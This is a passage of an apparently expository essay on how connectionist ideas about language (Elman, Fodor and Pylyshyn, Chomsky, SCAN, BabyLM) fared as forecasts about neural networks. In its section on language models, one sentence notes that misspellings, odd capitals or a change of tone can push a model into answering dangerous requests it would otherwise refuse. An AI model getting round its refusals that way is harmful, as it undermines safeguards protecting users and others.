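Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but said that the study of language had absorbed the network's core ideas. Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network and may yet be right about children, but their forecast about what networks could learn was wrong.

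### Elman's word-predicting network

Rumelhart and McClelland had supplied the right answer with every verb. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman had a network predict the next word, so the text itself supplied the answers. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 words and a small set of patterns, such as a person, then a verb of destruction, then something breakable, and joined them into a string of 27,534 words with no punctuation. He coded each word as a row of 31 digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so that no two words were more alike than any other two and nothing marked a word as a noun or a verb.

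The network had 31 input units, 31 output units and 150 "hidden" units between them. It also had 150 context units, which kept a copy of the hidden units' most recent activity. On the sentence "woman smash plate" (the words had no endings), training went as follows:

1. The input unit for "woman" switches on. The hidden units combine its signal with the context units' record of what came before.
2. The output units respond to the resulting pattern, and the strength of each is a guess at how likely its word is to come next. At first the guesses are worthless.
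3. The next word turns out to be "smash". The training procedure shifts the connections slightly, so that "smash" would have been a stronger guess. The context units copy the hidden pattern.
4. "Smash" goes in, along with this trace of "woman". The next word is "plate", and the connections shift towards that. Over the whole text, words for breakable things follow "smash" again and again, so the network comes to expect one.
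5. "Plate" goes in. The next word starts a new sentence, so the most the network can learn is that some noun will follow.

The network could not always predict the next word correctly, because several words can follow any given word. At best, it could match its predictions to how often each word actually followed, and after six passes through the text it came close.

To do this it had to treat some words alike. "Smash" and "break" often come before the same words, so the network should make similar guesses after each, which is easiest if the two words create similar patterns in its hidden units. Elman averaged the pattern for each word over all its occurrences and sorted the averages by similarity. They formed two large groups, nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they took an object. The nouns divided into living and nonliving things, the living things into people and animals, and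 the nonliving things partly into breakable things and food. He then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the text through the network without further training. The pattern for "zog" was close to the earlier pattern for "man".

Elman had built his sentences from groups of words, such as nouns. The experiment showed that a learner with no prior notion of a noun could recover these groups from word order alone. It couldn't show that the method would work on real English.

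Modern language models start with almost the same task. Here is how Elman's network compares with the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024:

| | Elman's network | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the next word | Predict the next word or piece of a word |
| Vocabulary | 29 words | About 128,000 pieces |
| Trainable connections | About 32,000 | 405 billion |
| Training text | 27,534 words, read six times | About 15 trillion pieces |
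| Memory of earlier text | 150 numbers | Up to 128,000 pieces, which it can consult directly |
| Later training | None | Examples of good answers, and human preferences |

Llama 3.1 has about 13 million times as many connections as Elman's network and learned from more than 500 million times as much text. It also has a different design, the Transformer, which does not compress everything it has read into one small pattern. Elman's central idea survived these changes. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) reports that many experiments suggest large models acquire sophisticated knowledge of grammar.

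Later work contradicted another of Elman's conclusions. In 1993 he reported that a network learned complex sentences only if it began with simple ones or with a short memory, and he suggested that children benefit from their early limitations. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found in 1999 that similar networks learned without either restriction. Developers now generally train language models on simple and complex text together.

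### Infants who learn from statistics

Many linguists doubted that people learn language from statistics at all. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport published evidence in *Science* that infants can at least find words this way. Speech has few pauses between words, so listeners need other clues to where a word ends. One clue is that a syllable predicts the next one better within a word than across a boundary. In "pretty baby", "pre" predicts "ty" better than "ty" predicts "ba".

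They played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech in which four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*, each occurred 45 times in random order. The speech had no pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable predicted the next with certainty. At the end of a word, any of the three other words could follow, so the probability dropped to one third. The infants then heard single items repeated for as long as they kept looking towards a blinking light.

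In the first experiment, 24 infants listened to the words for an average of 7.97 seconds and to the same syllables in a new order for 8.85 seconds. Infants in such experiments often listen longer to what is new. The second experiment was harder because its non-word sequences had also occurred in the speech, across word boundaries. Another 24 infants listened to the words for an average of 6.77 seconds and to these sequences for 7.60 seconds.

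These differences are under a second, though statistically significant. The words had also occurred more often than the sequences that crossed a word boundary, so infants might have just been counting. In 1998 the same researchers made both occur equally often, and infants still told them apart. Elman had earlier found a similar pattern in a network trained on letters with no spaces between words. Its prediction errors were high on the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on.

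The infant experiments show that people can learn from the statistics of speech, as connectionists had assumed, but not that they learn grammar the same way. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-olds who had heard patterns like "ga ti ga" recognised the pattern in new syllables, and argued that this required something like a rule.

### The hundred-step argument

Another connectionist expectation came from the sum about the brain's speed that Newell also used. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, had set it out in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. People recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. Taking 5 milliseconds for the neuron and 500 for the act:

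500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps

Conventional AI programs took millions of steps to do far simpler tasks, so the brain must do a vast number of things at once. Feldman and Ballard added that a neuron can send only a little information in that time, far too little for a complicated symbolic expression, so most of the knowledge must lie in the pattern of connections. Newell accepted the same limit but kept his production rules by letting them all match at once.

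The argument limits the depth of the computation, meaning the number of steps that must follow one another. It says nothing about how many units must work side by side, or how the connections get their strengths. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, turned it into a forecast. In a 2015 blog post he took 100 signals a second as the rate of a neuron, which gives 10 milliseconds a step, and considered tasks that people do in a tenth of a second:

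100 ÷ 10 = 10 steps

Ilya Sutskever concluded that a large network ten layers deep should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, given enough training examples. In a December 2024 talk, he showed a slide from ten years earlier with the same claim, and explained that he and his colleagues chose ten layers because that was the depth they knew how to train.

Inferring what a machine can do from what the brain does relies on two assumptions. One is that an artificial unit can do at least as much as a neuron, which some neuroscientists dispute. The other is that training will find the right connections, and the brain's speed gives no information about that. The conclusion held for image recognition. Networks surpassed people on the standard image classification test around 2015, though the best of them had about 150 layers. The argument also gives little guidance on tasks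 that take people hours. Models now solve hard problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps, so they are no longer limited to a small number of sequential steps.

### Hinton's forecasts

Hinton has made more dated forecasts than the other connectionists, mostly in interviews and talks.

- **Stories from video, 2014.** In an online question session he said he would be disappointed if, in five years, no machine could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. This was a miss on the date. Systems that did it well for ordinary videos arrived several years after 2019.
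- **Common sense, 2015.** Hannah Devlin reported in the *Guardian* that he expected computers to have common sense within a decade. He named no test. One that AI researchers used at the time asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." By 2019 the best language models got about 90% of these right, and by 2025 chatbots could hold a sensible conversation on most everyday subjects. This was a hit, though people still find odd failures.
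- **Radiology, 2016.** At a conference in Toronto he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years. He added that it might take ten. It was a clear miss at five years, and the ten run out in November 2026 with radiologists still in demand. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told him that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.
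- **Machines smarter than people, 2023.** When he left Google, Hinton told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more. Days later he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". That puts it between 2028 and 2043, so the forecast is still open. He gave the same range in August 2025.
- **Jobs and long projects, 2025.** In a CNN interview at the end of December, he expected AI to be able to replace many more jobs in 2026, and to do software projects lasting months within a few years. He said that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. METR's figures already showed faster growth than that. Both forecasts are still open.

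Hinton's radiology forecast failed because it treated progress on one skill as progress on a whole occupation. Networks did become good at spotting particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also handle rare cases, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Knowledge of human or artificial vision did not help predict whether networks could do those parts of the job.

Hinton shortened his forecast in 2023 because he had come to think that machines differed from brains in ways that favored the machines. How closely machines resembled people had little to do with it. He told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most about a trillion and yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He took this as a sign that the method used to train networks might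 be better than the brain's. Digital models can also share what they learn by copying connection strengths, which people cannot do.

### What the connectionists did not foresee

By Millière's account, research on neural networks as models of the mind gave only modest results for much of its history, and often compared badly with symbolic approaches. In 2012, 26 years after *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a network that Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. The connectionists waited about 30 years for a clear lead in their own test case, producing inflected words. Around 2016, networks beat the best rule-based systems at this task, often by more than ten percentage points, according to Kirov and Cotterell. Millière attributes the change to better training techniques, far larger datasets and more computing power.

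The connectionists knew that their computers were limiting them, and Rumelhart and McClelland had reduced the number of units to fit what was available. But there is little sign that anyone in the group expected larger networks alone to achieve so much. Hinton has said that Sutskever kept telling him to make networks bigger, that he thought this "a bit of a cop-out" because new ideas would be needed too, and that Sutskever turned out to be basically right. In 2017 Hinton told Steve LeVine of Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the connections in a multilayer network, and that the field should probably start again, partly because he did not believe the brain worked that way. The models that followed used backpropagation on a much larger scale.

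McClelland's later views have a better record. In 2020 he and four colleagues wrote that language models relied on the same general principles as the brain, but lacked a grasp of the situations that language describes and a memory beyond a fixed stretch of text. They proposed adding both, drawing on what neuroscientists know about the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new experiences quickly. Developers have since added images and several kinds of external memory, although seldom in the form he proposed. In a 2022 article he argued that networks would reach the abilities of scientists and mathematicians only if they learned to use human tools of thought and to solve problems in explicit, goal-directed steps. He gave no date or measure, but companies soon began to train models to work through mathematics step by step, which produced some of the largest gains of the following years.

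The connectionists arguably succeeded because they understood the mind. Their studies of people and brains led them to the ideas of learning from examples, spreading knowledge over many connections, and learning by prediction. The brain was also their reason to persist, because it proved that a large network of slow units can learn to see and talk.

The evidence is stronger that the connectionists chose a good method. Pinker and Prince noted in 1988 that the networks' learning procedure had no known counterpart in the nervous system, and Hinton came to share their doubt. If the networks succeeded because they resembled people, better networks should also be better models of people, and often they are not. The past-tense networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy fitted human answers less well than a set of rules did. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models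 in cognitive science*, point out that larger language models do not necessarily predict human reading times better than smaller ones, and that matching human behavior does not by itself reveal the mechanism behind it.

The connectionists' knowledge of the brain supported the claim that learning networks of simple units are enough for language and perception, and that claim has held up well so far. They could not work out from this knowledge when the networks would succeed or how large they had to be. They had the same knowledge in 2005, when most AI researchers preferred other methods and were getting better results with them.

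## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Pinker and Prince had criticised one network that learned the past tense. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that no connectionist network could be a correct theory of the mind. Their case rests on systematicity, the way some abilities come together, so that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They were writing about people, but later researchers took the argument as a forecast about machines and tested it many times on neural networks.

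### The argument, premise by premise

1. The ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know what "John saw Mary" means and have no idea about "Mary saw John", but no native speaker is like that.
2. Sentences have parts, and this explains the linkage. If "John" and "Mary" belong to the same class of phrase, the grammar lets them trade places, and each word keeps its meaning when it moves, then whoever understands one sentence has everything needed for the other.
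3. Thoughts come in linked groups too. Nobody can think that John saw Mary but not that Mary saw John.
4. So thoughts must also have parts. Whatever in the mind stands for "John saw Mary" must contain the same pieces as whatever stands for "Mary saw John", in a different arrangement.
5. In a connectionist network, a unit or a pattern of activity may stand for the whole thought, but it has no pieces that stand for John, Mary and seeing.
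6. Therefore the mind, as psychologists describe it, is not a connectionist network.

Linguists already had a similar argument from the unlimited number of sentences that people can in principle understand, but a critic could reply that real people only ever understand a finite number. The argument from systematicity avoids this reply because it relies only on ordinary observation of speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. They were "prepared to bet" that no animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

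A symbolic system is systematic by default. It stores the thought that John saw Mary as something like saw(John, Mary), a relation with two slots. Building that expression requires the two names, the relation and a rule for filling the slots, and the same rule builds saw(Mary, John). Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that a programmer could block the second expression by sorting names into classes and allowing only some of them in the first slot. But that takes an extra rule, which the programmer would need a reason to add.

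Networks, by contrast, need an extra step to be systematic. Suppose one unit stands for "John saw Mary". Nothing in the design requires the network to also have a unit for "Mary saw John". A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this doesn't explain how nature produces only minds that can think both thoughts.

### Smolensky's reply

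Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically and that it takes considerable ingenuity to build networks that are. He proposed doing so with an operation called the tensor product. The network has one pattern of activity for each thing and another for each role, and it binds a thing to a role by multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other.

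For a small example that leaves out the verb, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). Let the role of seer be (1, 1) and the role of the one seen (1, −1).

- John as seer: (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary as the one seen: (3, −3, 1, −1)
- "John saw Mary", the sum of the two: (4, −2, 3, 1)
- "Mary saw John", built the same way: (4, 2, 3, −1)

No single unit stands for John, and all four units are active for both sentences, but other units can recover the parts. To find the seer in "John saw Mary", they multiply each pair of numbers by the seer's pattern, add the two products and halve the sum. This gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, which is John's pattern. Any name can fill either role, so the scheme is systematic.

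Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that those four numbers don't really contain a representation of John, so it cannot affect what the mind does next, and that networks in general don't have to work this way. The first objection seems weak, because the network can recover the representation with a simple sum whenever necessary. The second is harder to answer. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma for connectionists: a network that does not explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

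### What the argument predicted, and what others made of it

Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that nobody will find minds with arbitrary gaps in what they can think, not that networks would behave unsystematically. They allowed that a network could behave systematically by running a symbolic mind, much as a computer's circuits run a program. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences. A table that lists all four produces perfect behavior but doesn't explain why every speaker should have exactly those four. If this is right, no test of behavior alone can settle the original question.

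Fodor and Pylyshyn came closer to a claim about machines in two places. They wrote that a network cannot have an expandable memory, because adding units changes its connections and so turns it into a different machine. Transformers partly avoid this problem, since the same connections can process a short text or a very long one, up to a limit. They also suspected that networks were good for little besides statistical inference, and doubted that much thinking consists of it. They meant this as a claim about psychology, and it would have been badly wrong as a forecast of what statistical learning would achieve in machines.

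It was Fodor and Pylyshyn's readers who turned the argument into a forecast. If nothing in a network's design guarantees that it can recombine what it knows, it is natural to expect that trained networks often won't be able to. By 2018, *Jump to better conclusions* attributed to Fodor and Pylyshyn the conjecture that networks "are unable to show strong generalization", and Gary Marcus had defended a related view in a 2001 book. The argument had become a claim that no network will reliably combine known parts in new ways without built-in symbolic structure. Three decades of small experiments gave mixed results.

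### SCAN and the "jump" test

Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, devised the best-known test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Their grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means jump, jump. "Jump opposite left after walk around left" means turn left and walk, four times over, then turn left twice and jump.

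They trained 180 designs of recurrent network, the type that reads a sentence one word at a time, and ran each design five times. In each experiment they held back a different part of the commands:

| Commands held back from training | Best average score (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| All combinations of "turn left" with other words | 90.3 |
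| All combinations of "jump" with other words | 1.2 |

In the "jump" experiment, the networks practised "jump" by itself thousands of times and saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns "jump" can follow "jump twice" at once. The networks almost never could, and the design that did best across all the experiments scored 0.08%.

The networks did better on "turn left" because its action also occurs inside other commands, such as "walk left", so their training included examples of it in combination. The action for "jump" appeared only on its own. Inside the network, the pattern for "run" was close to the patterns for "look" and "walk", while the pattern for "jump" was not close to any other. Elman's network could place "zog" by the words around it, but "jump" had no words around it in training. Lake and Baroni conceded that the test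 might be too opaque for a machine, and gave the best network some combinations of "jump" in training. With eight it got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8% and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the network could learn to combine "jump", but gradually, whereas a system that had found the rule would need no further examples.

Even a network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". However, networks trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, far better than they could have done by memorizing commands.

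The "jump" result counts as a success for the forecast, but only for standard networks trained from scratch. Changes in design soon helped. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that handles word order separately from word meaning and did much better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors showed no consistent pattern, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

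### Training a network to combine

Lake and Baroni later tried changing the training instead of the network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard Transformer and a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. In ordinary training a network learns one task. In meta-learning it practises on many related tasks, so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their version works as follows:

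1. A program invents a tiny language. Four nonsense words each stand for a colored disc, and three others stand for operations, such as "repeat the previous disc three times".
2. The network reads a few phrases with their translations, followed by a phrase without one, all in a single string. For example, "dax" is red, "kiki" is blue, "dax blicket" is red red red, and the question is "kiki blicket".
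3. Training shifts the connections towards the right answer, blue blue blue.
4. The program moves on to another language, in which the words mean something else. Memorising meanings is therefore useless, and the network has to work them out from the examples each time.
5. For the final test, the connections stay fixed and the network gets a language it has not met. One disc word appears in the examples only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN.

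Human volunteers did the same task with no such practice. About four in five of their answers followed the rules exactly, and many of their mistakes had a pattern, such as giving one disc for each word. One version of the network, which also trained on human answers, matched the volunteers' success rate and made their typical mistakes. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found that only this method matched people in both systematicity and flexibility. Purely symbolic models were systematic but too rigid. Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

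### The 2026 retest

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on rule-following answers and described as perfectly systematic. They started with new phrases in the same test language, where "surround" puts the disc on its left on both sides of the disc on its right, "after" swaps the order of two parts and "thrice" repeats a disc three times. Lake and Baroni's network had succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", where "blue" is the word it had seen only on its own. The answer is six blue discs, so the network could not get their order wrong.

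Goodale and Mascarenhas changed one word to make the phrase "red surround blue after blue thrice", for which the correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. Across all assignments of words to meanings, the network gave this answer 46% of the time, or 70% if one also accepts a second way of grouping the phrase. Accuracy was 62% when the new color was green and 16% when it was yellow. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network got 51 right under every assignment, 25 wrong under every assignment, and 24 right under only some.

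The network was trained on operations that produced between two and eight discs, and it did worse outside that range. It could learn a word that means "repeat eight times" but not one that means "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". It failed even when it only had to copy the answer from its input. A newly trained network that had seen no operations with an output of four discs could not reliably handle those, although it had seen shorter and longer outputs.

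The retest shows that Lake and Baroni claimed too much. It does not show that the network is worse than people on these phrases, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people, though they strongly suspect people would not fail in this way. The network is also small and was trained only on this game, so its failure to count to nine is weak evidence about networks trained on a large share of the world's text.

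### Language models and what is left for symbols

Large language models have had a different kind of practice, on text full of new combinations. When Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 their disc task, it scored 58%, worse than the volunteers. In James Devitt's New York University announcement of the 2023 result, Baroni said that such models had improved but "still struggle with compositional generalization".

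The models had already done well on SCAN itself. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed an OpenAI model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. It then got at least 99% of the commands right, even those with long action sequences. The researchers had supplied the method, and SCAN had been public for years, so the model's training data may have included it. But the model did not need the thousands of examples that the 2017 networks had trained on.

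Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) review the broader evidence in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* and find that a gap remains between networks and people in combining ideas, but that it is smaller than ever. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have read. But misspellings, odd capitals or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, and image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. People don't always follow strict rules either. Like language models, they judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

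Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people's ability to combine ideas is no longer evidence for symbols inside the head, because neural networks can combine ideas too. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between two kinds of explanation. One states the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like, and the other states the steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. For bird flight, the first kind is aerodynamics and the second describes feathers and muscles. On their view, symbolic rules describe the problem that minds solve, because language, logic and mathematics are systems of rules, but the steps inside the head may be more like those of a neural network.

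This lets connectionists suggest that no minds have arbitrary gaps because the languages they learn are systematic. The best objection is Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about animals. An animal that can learn about squares larger than triangles can't get its systematicity from language, though perhaps it gets similar practice from the physical world, where almost any object can be larger than another. Goodale and Mascarenhas would add that good behavior after training still leaves the explanation open.

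Looking inside the networks may help decide this. Researchers have traced how one language model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining one. That resembles an operation on symbols, and if such mechanisms were general, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network implements the theory they defended. But unlike a symbolic rule, this mechanism fails when the sentence changes slightly.

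### Scoring the argument

As an explanation of human thought, the argument is still contested, and no result from a machine has refuted it. Others read into it a claim about what machines require, and that claim has partly failed. It held for the networks of 2017, which were closely related to those Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It does not hold for neural networks in general, because Transformers without any built-in grammar now combine ideas across almost every subject, though less reliably than a rule would. Nobody who relied on the argument said how much training would change the outcome.

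Fodor and Pylyshyn also claimed that a symbolic architecture is enough for systematicity. This is true almost by definition, as Soar's rule for filling jugs illustrates. The claim was of little use for forecasting, because Soar still lacked knowledge that it could combine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't address how much data networks need, but Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that networks might need so much partly because they lack systematicity. A learner that grasps how "daxy" works as an adjective can immediately use it in every sentence. This suggestion has held up better than the forecast that networks would fail. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a language model, and report that models trained on only as much language as a person encounters are much less impressive.

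## Chomsky and the generative linguists on what neural networks can learn

Before Fodor and Pylyshyn, linguists were already debating whether a learner could work out the grammar of a language just from hearing it. Noam Chomsky, who has dominated linguistics since the late 1950s, argued that children could not, and that much of grammar must be innate. Generative linguists, who follow him in this, study grammar as a system of rules in the speaker's mind. Some of them have also made claims about what machines can learn from text, and those are easier to check.

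### Chomsky and Pereira on the probability of a sentence

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably nobody had ever said either, so he concluded that a statistical model would have to reject both for the same reason, although any English speaker can tell that the first is grammatical and the second is not. In 1969 he called the notion of a sentence's probability "entirely useless".

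The argument assumes that a statistical model has nothing to go on when it meets a new combination of words. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) objects that by the same reasoning nobody could infer the laws of physics from observed events. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira answered Chomsky with a calculation. His model looked only at the previous word, but it passed through 16 hidden classes of words, which it had formed by itself from newspaper text:

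P(next word | word) = sum over classes c of P(c | word) × P(next word | c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "colorless" is followed by a word from a certain class half the time, and that "green" makes up a thousandth of that class. The model then gives "green" a probability of at least 0.0005 after "colorless", even if the pair never appeared in its training text. Pereira multiplied such probabilities along each string and found that Chomsky's grammatical sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse.

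That refutes the 1957 example, but it doesn't show that probability and grammaticality are the same. Generative linguists still insist that they differ, since a grammatical sentence can be very improbable. Pereira's model was also much too simple to represent clauses.

### Forming a question

English speakers turn "The girl can dance" into "Can the girl dance?" A child who hears many such pairs could explain them by either of two rules:

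- **By order:** move the first "can" to the front.
- **By structure:** move the "can" of the main clause to the front.

The rules give the same question for short sentences but not for "The girl who can sing can dance". A child going by order would move the "can" in the relative clause and say "Can the girl who sing can dance?" Going by structure gives the correct "Can the girl who can sing dance?" Moving the last "can" would also work here, but it would turn "The girl can see the boy who can sing" into "Can the girl can see the boy who sing?" The correct rule treats "the girl who can sing" as one unit, however many words it has. Linguists call such a unit a constituent, and they call the nesting of constituents hierarchical syntax.

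In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky said that the rule based on word order looks simpler to a learner who receives sentences as strings of words, and that a person might hardly ever hear a question that proves it wrong. Children nevertheless go by structure, so he concluded that they must come prepared to look for it.

In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children, aged three to five, ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. The children made many mistakes, often saying "is" twice, but none made the mistake that the word-order rule predicts. Linguists still dispute how poor the evidence available to children is. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found the crucial kind of question in newspapers and other texts. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that fewer than one in a thousand questions in speech to children are of this kind.

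### From children to machines

The argument yields a forecast about machines if one also assumes that a neural network has no innate preference for structure and that its training text leaves the choice between rules as open as a child's experience does. The network should then settle on the rule based on word order, or on no consistent rule. More generally, the forecast is that no learner without innate grammar will acquire hierarchical syntax.

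In 1968, in a passage that Hao (2025) quotes, Chomsky came close to making a claim about machines, though not a dated prediction. He wrote that the structures computational methods could produce were "simply not those that must be postulated to underlie the use of language". This statement applies to any amount of data, while the argument about children applies only to what a child hears, so the two need separate tests.

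### Tests with plenty of text

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because it depends on sentence structure. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg trained a recurrent network, a descendant of Elman's, on about 120,000 Wikipedia sentences, telling it whether each verb was singular or plural. It got fewer than 1% of the test sentences wrong overall, but about 18% when four nouns of the wrong number stood between subject and verb. A network trained only to predict the next word made about eight times as many errors overall. They concluded that word prediction was not enough to teach such dependencies.

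That conclusion lasted two years. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained better-tuned recurrent networks to do nothing but predict words, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They then borrowed Chomsky's trick and replaced the content words in their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, so that meaning could not help. One sentence began "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance". The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network preferred the correct form of the verb, where guessing would score 50:

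| Language | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian volunteers scored 94.5 and 88.4 on the same material, only two or three points above the network.

In 2018, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues tested neural networks on a harder construction. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the word "what" (the filler) goes with a missing object after "devoured" (the gap). Each requires the other, so "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" is wrong, and so is "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise". The researchers measured how unexpected each continuation was by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gives to the next word, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a network has learned the construction,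 "what" should lower the surprisal where the object is missing and raise it where the object is present. Two recurrent networks, one trained on 90 million words and the other on nearly a billion, showed both effects, even across long stretches of text. Their predictions also reflected some, but not all, of the restrictions that linguists call islands, which stop English speakers from asking "What did the guest leave after the host broke?"

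Sceptics have since found harder cases. *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023) discusses phrases like "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to", where "the person" is the object of both verbs, so both clauses need a gap. GPT-4 preferred an ungrammatical version that filled the second gap, with John talking to Ed. The paper offers this exchange only as an illustration. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found that three OpenAI models asked to judge sentences were often wrong, changed their answers and leaned towards "yes". But in a later study, described in Language Log's *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT agreed with linguists 89% of the time.

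Despite these failures, the unlimited claim still doesn't hold. Hierarchical syntax is more than any one construction, but networks with no built-in grammar have learned a great deal of it from text.

### Tests with a child's share

The evidence is mixed on the limited claim about what a child could learn without innate help. A child learning English hears at most 100 million words by the age of 12, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). The training text of the Llama 3 models was up to 150,000 times longer.

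In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested neural networks on Chomsky's own construction, the formation of questions. They trained the networks, including Transformers, on roughly nine million words of transcribed speech to children. The networks predicted such speech well, but their questions fitted the rule based on word order better than the rule based on structure, as one would expect from Chomsky's argument. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman had found the opposite in 2020 with BERT, a Google Transformer trained on some three billion words. After further training on examples that fitted both rules, BERT followed the structural rule for questions and for two of the three other constructions they tested. Networks can therefore learn to prefer structure from text, but they may need a lot of it.

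The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, asks teams to train a model on at most 100 million words, about 40% of which are speech to children or text written for children. The organisers test grammar partly with 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and count how often a model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The 2023 winner got about 85% right. Llama 2, trained on two trillion word pieces, got 84%, and individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. When trained on only 10 million words, the winning design scored around 80%.

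These results undercut the idea that learning grammar requires trillions of words, but they do not settle how children learn it. The models trained on the same text many times, and much of it was writing no toddler would hear. The questions that would decide Chomsky's example are a tiny part of any such test, so a high average score can hide failure on them. Ten million words is also roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and by then children already form these questions correctly.

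### Impossible languages

A second claim is that machines learn too well, because they can learn languages that children can't. If children are born with a grammar that limits which languages they can learn, there must be some conceivable languages they can't learn. The usual examples have rules that depend on counting words, such as always putting "not" after the third word.

The evidence about people is limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) recounts the case of Christopher, a man with a gift for languages and impaired general abilities, whom researchers exposed to Berber and to Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. Neither he nor the control groups learned the rules that ignored structure. In brain scans, a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to possible and impossible rules. *Language models as tools for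 investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out that the decisive experiment, raising children on an impossible language, would be unethical.

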